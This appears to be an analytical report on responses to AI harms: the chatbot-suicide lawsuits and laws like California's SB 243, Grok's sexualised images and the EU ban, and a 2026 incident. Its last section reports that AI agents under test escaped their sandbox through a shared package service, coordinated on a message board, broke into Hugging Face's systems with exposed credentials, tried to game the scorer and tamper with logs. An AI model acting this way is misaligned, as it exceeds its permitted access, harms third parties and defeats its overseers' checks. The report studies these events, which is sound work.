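| Character.AI, 29 October 2025 | Announced an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | 372 | 43 |
| Character.AI, 25 November 2025 | Deadline for that ban | 399 | 70 |
| OpenAI, 26 August 2025 | Published a list of safeguards it planned to improve | 0 | – |
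| OpenAI, 16 September 2025 | Announced that it would predict users' ages | 21 | 0 |
| OpenAI, 29 September 2025 | Parental controls | 34 | 13 |
| OpenAI, 18 December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | 114 | 93 |
| OpenAI, 20 January 2026 | Began introducing age prediction | 147 | 126 |

The intervals don't prove that the lawsuits caused the changes. OpenAI's list appeared on the day the Raines sued (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*), so at least part of it must have been ready beforehand, and the company had introduced reminders to take breaks three weeks before the suit. But it announced age prediction on the day of the hearing, which is hard to put down to chance.

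The easiest changes came first. Adding a pop-up takes little work, while excluding children from a companion chatbot means losing users. Character.AI took a year to exclude them, and when it did, it cited questions from regulators as well as news reports. The day before, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. By the company's own estimate, under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, so the loss was real but manageable.

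OpenAI's parental controls let a parent set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off its memory and receive an alert if the system detects that a teenager may be in acute distress. They work only if parent and child link their accounts. Under OpenAI's principles for under-18s, the model should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals and encourage support from people offline. OpenAI predicts users' ages from signals such as the times of day they are active, and applies the settings for teenagers when the prediction is uncertain. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with tighter limits and parental controls.

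### OpenAI's figures and the question of cause

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate implies roughly 1.2 million people. A further 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These figures show that a great many distressed people talk to ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT caused their distress. In a 2023 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about a fifth of US high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already in trouble. ChatGPT could harm some of them and help others without changing the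 0.15 per cent figure. The estimate is also uncertain because such conversations are rare and software has to identify them.

Estimating the causal effect would require a comparison, for instance between similar users who happened to get different versions of a model. OpenAI is best placed to do this because it holds the data. The lawsuits can't settle the general question, because a court decides whether a product was a substantial factor in one death, and plaintiffs choose which conversations to quote.

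OpenAI said in its August 2025 post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. That weakness matters in a case like Adam's, which involved thousands of messages over seven months. By October the company reported that its newest model gave the desired response in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. The standard is imprecise, since clinicians who helped to grade such answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

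### California's SB 243

Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025). That was 100 days after Garcia sued and 71 days before Adam died. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, quotes Padilla citing a teenager's death in Florida as a reason for the bill. The bill was therefore a response to Sewell's death, but it was proposed before Adam's, which came three days after the hearing.

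The final text is in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). It differs considerably from the April version.

| Subject | Bill in April 2025 | Law signed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging heavy use | Operators take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the chatbot more | Removed |
| Saying it is an AI | Every user is told at the start and every three hours | Operators tell anyone who could reasonably mistake it for a person. They tell all known minors, and remind them every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break |
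| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, with referral to crisis services | A published protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing such content, with the same referral |
| Sexual content | Nothing | Reasonable measures to stop the chatbot showing known minors sexually explicit images or telling them to take part in such conduct |
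| Yearly reports | How often the operator detected suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | From July 2027, how often the operator issued a crisis referral, and what its protocols are |
| Outside audits | Regular | Removed |
| Warning | Companion chatbots may not suit some minors | The same |
| Lawsuits | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The same |

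The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, as well as limited video-game characters and simple voice assistants. In April, business groups had complained that the definition would cover general-purpose models. The definition can still cover an assistant like ChatGPT, which matters because Adam did not start out looking for a companion.

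The Assembly narrowed the bill. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), a floor analysis, shows that on 3 July the bill still restricted manipulative ways of maximising use. The last amendments date from 4 September, nine days after the Raines sued. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes the Assembly's changes as a significant narrowing. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and the state's paediatricians had supported the bill in April but no longer appeared among its supporters. The second death may have helped the bill pass, but it didn't stop legislators from weakening it. The Senate had passed the bill by 28 votes to 5 in June, and LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records that the Senate accepted the amended version by 33 to 3 on 11 September. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October, 48 days after the Raines sued.

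It is unclear whether the law would have prevented either death. Garcia, who had testified for it at several hearings, said after the signing that a chatbot "will not be able to speak to a child or vulnerable individual about suicide", in a statement from Senator Padilla's office. The law requires less than that: operators must have a protocol for preventing harmful content, but they write it themselves, and the only element the law specifies is referral to crisis services. By the Raines' own account, ChatGPT already made such referrals. If another chatbot behaved as they describe, its operator might still be in breach, but a court would have to decide that its protocol was inadequate.

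The Raines asked the court for much more than SB 243 requires, including age verification, parental consent, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, alerts to parents and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI later voluntarily adopted weaker versions of some of these measures. Another California bill, AB 1064, would have gone further than SB 243 by keeping many companion chatbots away from children, but Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243. He said it could ban minors from using the technology altogether.

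### Other governments

Italy acted before either case was public. In February 2023 its data protection authority used existing privacy law to order Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the risks to minors and the lack of any real age check. New York also passed a companion-chatbot law in May 2025, before the Raines sued. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes the law's transparency and safety provisions as similar to those in SB 243.

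The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry on 11 September 2025, 16 days after the Raines filed their suit. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and how they profit from engagement. The FTC used its power to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so it did not need a new rule or proof of harm.

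Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October, 42 days after the parents testified. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, and make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that encourage suicide or sexual conduct. Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue over AI systems under product liability law. States continued to legislate despite federal efforts to override their AI laws. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in early 2026. Washington's law restricts manipulative techniques that keep minors engaged, much like the clause California deleted.

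China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China had published a draft in December 2025, after both American lawsuits. Under the draft, a human would take over the conversation when a user spoke explicitly of suicide, and the provider would contact a guardian or emergency contact. Users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. Larger providers would also have to carry out security assessments. These requirements were much more demanding than those of SB 243 and more intrusive, because a provider can't contact a user's guardian without knowing who the user is.

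### Why parents moved faster than researchers

Researchers had warned about emotional dependence on chatbots before the public knew of either death. In an MIT Technology Review essay on 5 August 2024, Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn argued that chatbots which reflect users' wishes back at them could become extremely addictive. Three days later, OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for GPT-4o that some testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, and it called for more study. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted both documents at length in its analysis of SB 243, which legislators introduced only after Garcia's suit.

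The researchers were describing a risk to an unknown number of people, which usually leads to more research, whereas the parents could name a child, a product and a company. These cases fit Keck and Sikkink's hypothesis about which norms spread best, and the lawsuits were largely an attempt to show that the chain from cause to injury was short.

Unlike researchers, parents could also compel a company to respond. A court has to rule on a complaint within existing law, even when the science is unsettled. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that on 21 May 2025, seven months after Garcia sued, the judge let most of her claims proceed but dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Garcia is a lawyer, and the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that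 she founded an organisation to warn people about chatbots. She and her lawyers were norm entrepreneurs in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense.

Her lawyers came from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which also represented the Raines. These groups and state attorneys general could reuse arguments that others had tried against social media companies. The attorneys general already had consumer protection laws to enforce, many are elected, and child safety appeals to both parties. On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for it if they knowingly harmed children. Their immediate concern was a Reuters report that Meta's internal rules had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors.

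The researchers' work still mattered because it gave the parents terms for describing the chatbots' behaviour. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) accused companies of designing chatbots with human-like mannerisms and heightened sycophancy, and the Raines' complaint uses almost the same words. Mahari and Pataranutaporn had used "sycophancy" for the same behaviour a year earlier. One would expect this from Kingdon's account of policy windows.

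### Free speech, age checks and privacy

EFF opposed SB 243 on free-speech grounds. It argued that a rule about how a chatbot responds to suicidal thoughts regulates speech by its content and so must meet the strictest constitutional test. EFF thought preventing suicide was probably a good enough reason for a law, but that the word "protocol" was too vague for operators to know how to comply. Courts had already blocked two Californian laws meant to protect children online, so there was a real risk that they would block SB 243 too.

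Legislators answered part of the objection by removing the clause on rewards and engagement, which EFF had also attacked. The other reply is that these rules and lawsuits concern how a company designs a product, and that courts usually let states require factual notices about commercial products. In Garcia's case, the judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. But the parties settled before any appeal court considered the point. A design rule that specifies which subjects a chatbot may discuss is also hard to separate from a rule about speech.

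Most of SB 243's protections for children apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor. This spares adults from having to show identification, but it also gives a careless operator a reason not to find out users' ages. Age prediction avoids asking everyone for documents, but it makes mistakes. An adult whom OpenAI's system takes for a teenager can regain full access by supplying a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI argues that inconveniencing some adults is better than treating children as adults. Everyone still loses some privacy, because the system has to analyse all users' behaviour to identify the children.

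Alerts to parents create a similar problem. A teenager whose parents are abusive, or who has told a chatbot something they are hiding at home, may be worse off if the company contacts the family. Other teenagers may stop confiding in anyone. To reduce these risks, OpenAI limits alerts to signs of acute distress and has people review them first. That seems reasonable where a life may be at risk, but its value depends on how often the system is right, which outsiders can't judge unless OpenAI publishes its error rates.

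Character.AI's financial trouble has made the privacy objection more concrete. The National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026) reports that the company's records include private conversations, information about users' health and its own guesses about their ages. Its privacy policy allows it to disclose chat transcripts in connection with a sale. Data collected to protect children can therefore end up with a buyer who has other uses for it.

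### The lawsuits in late 2026

Garcia settled with Character.AI and Google in January 2026, according to NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*. RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reports five settled cases in all. The settlements compensated families sooner than a trial would have, but left no court ruling on whether the chatbots had caused the harm. Kentucky also sued Character.AI in January, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

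OpenAI faces dozens of private suits. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died cite the company's published rules for its models against it. They argue that OpenAI made refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override, but gave its guidance on medical advice less force. Publishing norms can make a company easier to sue, which gives other companies a reason to publish vaguer ones.

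Another suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died on 22 April 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death, and that nobody alerted them (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced the suit in October along with two other cases. The suit will test whether optional controls are enough, since OpenAI alerts only parents who have linked their account to their child's.

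In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, eight more sued separately: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, and that the same consumer-protection approach won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users lead the industry.

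Some of the states' demands go well beyond protecting children. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports a proposal to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they share human values. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states also cite cybersecurity incidents. The attorneys general are using harm to teenagers, which voters readily understand, to bring more speculative risks before a court. Birkland says groups use focusing events in this way. However, a judge may not accept that a consumer protection claim can cover such risks.

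Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, and said it would close the platform unless it found a buyer to keep it running. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company expected a sale by late November or early December. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked that any sale protect children and users' data. Character.AI's limits on minors are voluntary, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that a buyer could reverse them. SB 243 would still apply to a buyer operating in California, but it does not require anyone to keep children out of open-ended chat.

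## Grok's sexualised images and the bans that followed

On 29 December 2025, the social network X gave its users a tool for altering photographs with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Within days, people were using it to undress women and girls in real photographs, and Grok's account posted many of the results publicly. Anyone could see the images and which product had made them, whereas the conversations in the Garcia and Raine lawsuits were private until lawyers quoted them.

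### Millions of images in eleven days

AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026), the group found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of those, 81 per cent showed people presenting as women, and 2 per cent showed people whom Google's Gemini model judged to look 18 or younger. AI Forensics also identified more than 350 public figures, about a third of them politicians.

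The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65 per cent, were sexualised, including 101 images of children.

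CCDH defined "sexualised" broadly. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that the definition covered sexual positions, bodily fluids and revealing clothing, including underwear and swimwear. Consent was not part of the definition, so a picture of a willing adult in a swimsuit would count. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low, but even the lower figure would be more than 18,000.

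The New York Times (2026) separately estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. It used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images that Grok had posted in the first week of January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The estimate is compatible with CCDH's three million, which also includes men and children and covers two more days.

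The people depicted included Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. Others were not public figures, such as a girl whose before-school selfie someone had altered. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still view it.

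Musk at first joined in, reposting generated pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis. xAI then limited image editing to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people in photographs on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) reports that the second restriction applied only where such images were illegal, and that AI Forensics found users could still get around the limits.

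### Regulators with existing powers

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. The blocks also cut off every lawful use of the chatbot. Both governments restored access within about a month, after X promised further safeguards.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. It already had powers under the Online Safety Act 2023, whose duties on illegal content had been in force since March 2025. It can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases ask a court to have a service blocked. Musk accused Britain of looking for an excuse for censorship. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open at the start of December 2026, with no findings against X.

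The Act was poorly suited to Grok because it regulates services on which people share content. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that on 3 February Ofcom determined that xAI, which makes Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Ofcom could therefore investigate whether X had protected people from illegal images, but not whether xAI should have released the tool. In February and March its researchers tested Grok and X through their own accounts. In October Ofcom set aside the duties that specifically protect children, to concentrate on illegal content. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes get past X's age checks and reach pornography, but X had fixed this flaw, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. In September Ofcom (2026) also warned the wider technology industry that it had only weeks to put in place measures against illegal intimate images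 and deepfakes.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January and two days later formally demanded that it stop producing and distributing such images. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok until the end of 2026. It then opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue.

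### How the ban entered the Omnibus

The Commission's spokesperson called Grok's images "clearly illegal", but on 11 March the Commission confirmed in a letter to a member of the European Parliament that the EU's AI Act did not ban systems capable of making them. European rules already made it illegal to produce and share such material, but no rule specifically targeted the AI tools, according to The Star's *EU moves to ban AI that creates nonconsensual sexual images* (2026).

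A law that could fill this gap was already under negotiation. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to simplify the AI Act and delay its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The proposal became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026).

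| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone | Duties start once technical standards are available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | The same, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Duties start on 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Six more months to comply | Four more months |
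| AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material | No ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

France and Spain won the amendment in the Council, where national governments negotiate, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole package without it, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*. The Council added the ban to its draft position on 10 March, 71 days after X launched the feature.

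The four governments had unusual leverage because the package had a deadline, which a separate bill against sexual deepfakes would not have had. The high-risk duties would begin to apply on 2 August 2026 unless the package delaying them became law first. Legislators gave the delay "utmost priority" for that reason, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

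In the Parliament, the members leading the negotiations left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. The Greens proposed one, and Kim van Sparrentak, one of their negotiators, says in *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU*, published by her own group, Greens/EFA, that they "had to push hard against Conservatives". On 11 March, a day after the governments, centre-right and centre-left members agreed on a package that included the ban. The full Parliament backed the package on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

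Negotiators for the two institutions reached a deal in early May. In June the Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Neither vote shows how many members supported the ban itself, because they had to accept or reject it along with the delays. The Greens, for example, wanted the ban but described the Commission's proposal as deregulation "under the pretext of cutting red tape".

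Demands for a ban predated the affair. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) reports that the Parliament had called for action against "nudify" apps in November 2025, in a resolution on protecting children online. It also cites Institute for Strategic Dialogue research that found 181 nudify sites, which together averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December and March. Politicians therefore knew of the problem, and some had a remedy in mind. Grok brought the images onto a major social network, with a cabinet minister among the victims, while a suitable bill was open for amendment. This is an unusually clear example of Kingdon's three streams (problems, policies and politics) converging.

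### What the ban covers

The amended AI Act prohibits AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks the ban if it intends its system for either purpose. It also breaks the ban if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. An organisation using an AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such material.

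According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies.

The safeguards test would probably have required xAI to build in filters before launching the feature, instead of adding limits more than a week later. The amendments also give the Commission authority over AI systems embedded in the largest platforms, and over the companies that make those systems if they belong to the same group as the platform. The Commission will therefore be able to investigate both X and xAI, whereas Ofcom could investigate X but not xAI.

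But much of what Grok produced would fall outside the ban. The preamble excludes partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity, so it excludes many of the bikini and underwear pictures in CCDH's three million. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions a fake picture of Busch in a bikini when describing the outrage that led to the ban, yet such a picture may not breach it. The clause on children takes its definition from a 2011 directive that focuses on explicit sexual conduct and sexual organs, so it may not cover some of the swimwear pictures of children either.

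The ban also does not cover cartoonish images, accidental output, or capabilities that a supplier develops but does not put on the market. Nor does it cover a model that can produce such images only after significant modification, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can retrain them. The AI Act does not regulate people who use AI in a purely personal capacity, so a teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate is subject to criminal law instead.

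Enforcement started slowly. On 2 December, according to the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, nine of the EU's ten most popular nudify sites were still accessible. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities meant to enforce the Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day, under the Digital Services Act, what they were doing about nudify apps on their services. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they knew how it would interpret "reasonable and adequate" in the end.

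### The Take It Down Act

The United States had legislated before the Grok incident. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, after Congress passed it almost unanimously. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

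Congress gave platforms a year to prepare for the Take It Down Act's removal duty, so the duty began on 19 May 2026, more than four months after Grok's images spread. In January, prosecutors could use the Act against someone who had published an illegal image, but the Federal Trade Commission could not yet penalise X under it for leaving the image up.

The Act would have been a weak remedy even if all of it had been in force. It regulates publication, so releasing an image generator without filters does not in itself breach it. The removal duty also relies on victims to find each image and request its removal, and CCDH estimated that Grok was producing about 190 sexualised images a minute. Like the European ban, the Act mostly covers nudity and explicit sexual content, so it would not have applied to many of the bikini pictures. Congress foresaw the harm but did not anticipate that a large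 platform would both supply the tool and publish the images it made.

### Why the ban passed so quickly

The central difficulty in the chatbot cases was establishing harm, but European legislators did not have to do this for Grok's images. The victims were identifiable, the injury was to their own bodies and reputations, and the causal chain was about as short as possible. Keck and Sikkink expect norms to spread in cases like this.

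Existing law also helped the ban, which built on an older norm rather than competing with one. The EU had criminalised child sexual abuse material in 2011 and non-consensual intimate deepfakes in 2024, so legislators only had to extend an accepted prohibition from the images to the products that made them.

The ban also faced little opposition from anyone with much to lose. xAI had restricted its own tool before the Council or the Parliament took up the ban, and a company that already had good filters would need to change little. Legislators mostly disagreed about whether the AI Act needed an explicit ban or could rely on broader provisions. The final wording reassured suppliers of general image generators, since they break the law only if their safeguards are inadequate.

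The high-risk duties had none of these advantages. They are expensive to comply with, the technical standards were late, and a person rejected by a biased hiring system may never learn that AI was involved. The EU postponed the duties for such systems by sixteen months in the same law that banned nudify apps.

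## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and how laboratories changed their practice

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line.) Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until 20 July. The breach left traces mainly in server logs, while anyone browsing X could see what Grok had produced. OpenAI itself wrote most of the first new rules after the breach, whereas European legislators wrote the ban that followed Grok.

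### How a test became a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a security flaw and build a working attack on it. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. It also left out the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that help prevent its commercial agents from taking unauthorised actions. Instead, it relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the agents. They had no direct internet connection, but they could download software through an internal package service that had one.

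OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the origins of the breach to ordinary training tasks in May. One agent, which had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not access, tried to get them by attacking the package service, but failed. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

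OpenAI had two more chances to stop the agents before the breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the service crashed under the load, and the next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. On 8 July agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw and started a new board.

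The agents then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed, and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. In less than 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and read a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

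Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The next day, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. OpenAI made its findings public on 21 July.

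### Scale and motive

OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They counted about 1,200 agents using the message board, even though sandboxes should have kept the agents apart. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators also found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 had taken part in the attack.

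The models write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators could compare it with what the agents did. OpenAI concluded that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions to the test online. The outside investigators reached a somewhat different conclusion. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their investigation, within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. On this account, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If that is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

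The test itself contributed strongly to the agents' behaviour. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to collaborate and to be persistent, so it rarely gave up.

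### A badly run test or a loss of control

The breach can reasonably be called an ordinary containment failure. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, given them some tasks with no known solution, removed the safeguards, connected every sandbox to one shared service and let the test continue after an alert. Security engineers already knew how to avoid most of these mistakes. OpenAI also found in early experiments that adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was cautiously mapping out what it could do.

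This explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that the behaviour began in May, when the agents were filling in spreadsheets and looking for protein data. OpenAI found that its training had encouraged the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. One agent, which had to recreate software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. In one training run behind the research model, OpenAI found that such probing became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

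OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as of security, CyberScoop reports. The agents got out because their sandbox was faulty, and their training helps explain why they tried. At least one agent, however, recognised another's uploads as malicious and declined to take part.

OpenAI lost control in the sense that its agents attacked a company against OpenAI's wishes, and it found out only after the victim had gone public. But the agents seem to have been pursuing a passing score, and OpenAI shut the test down once it knew. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". Like the shuttle's eroded O-rings, the evidence can be read as a warning or as reassurance.

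### Other intrusions and the delay in reporting them

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described two incidents at organisations that test its models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had given agents live internet access so that they could download tools while attacking a simulated network. AISI identified 19 events in which agents exceeded the limits of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another company's models. AISI had told the agents which systems were out of scope but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

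Irregular, a private testing company, had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target of one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into that website. The model apparently mistook the site for part of the exercise, so this was a much simpler failure than the one at OpenAI.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The disclosure came at least 91 days after the first of those events. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* also reports that OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government website and hijacked a German-language site. Google has had similar incidents, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

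The table gives the delays for the cases that OpenAI has described in most detail.

| Event | Date of event | Discovery | First notice to another organisation | Publication | Days from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training reach the internet and use exposed Hugging Face credentials | 26 May | About 26 May, for the internet access | No date given | 26 August | 92 |
| Agents take control of OpenAI's package service | 26 June | Partly on 27 June, more fully on 5 July | The software's supplier, 6 July | 26 August | 61 |
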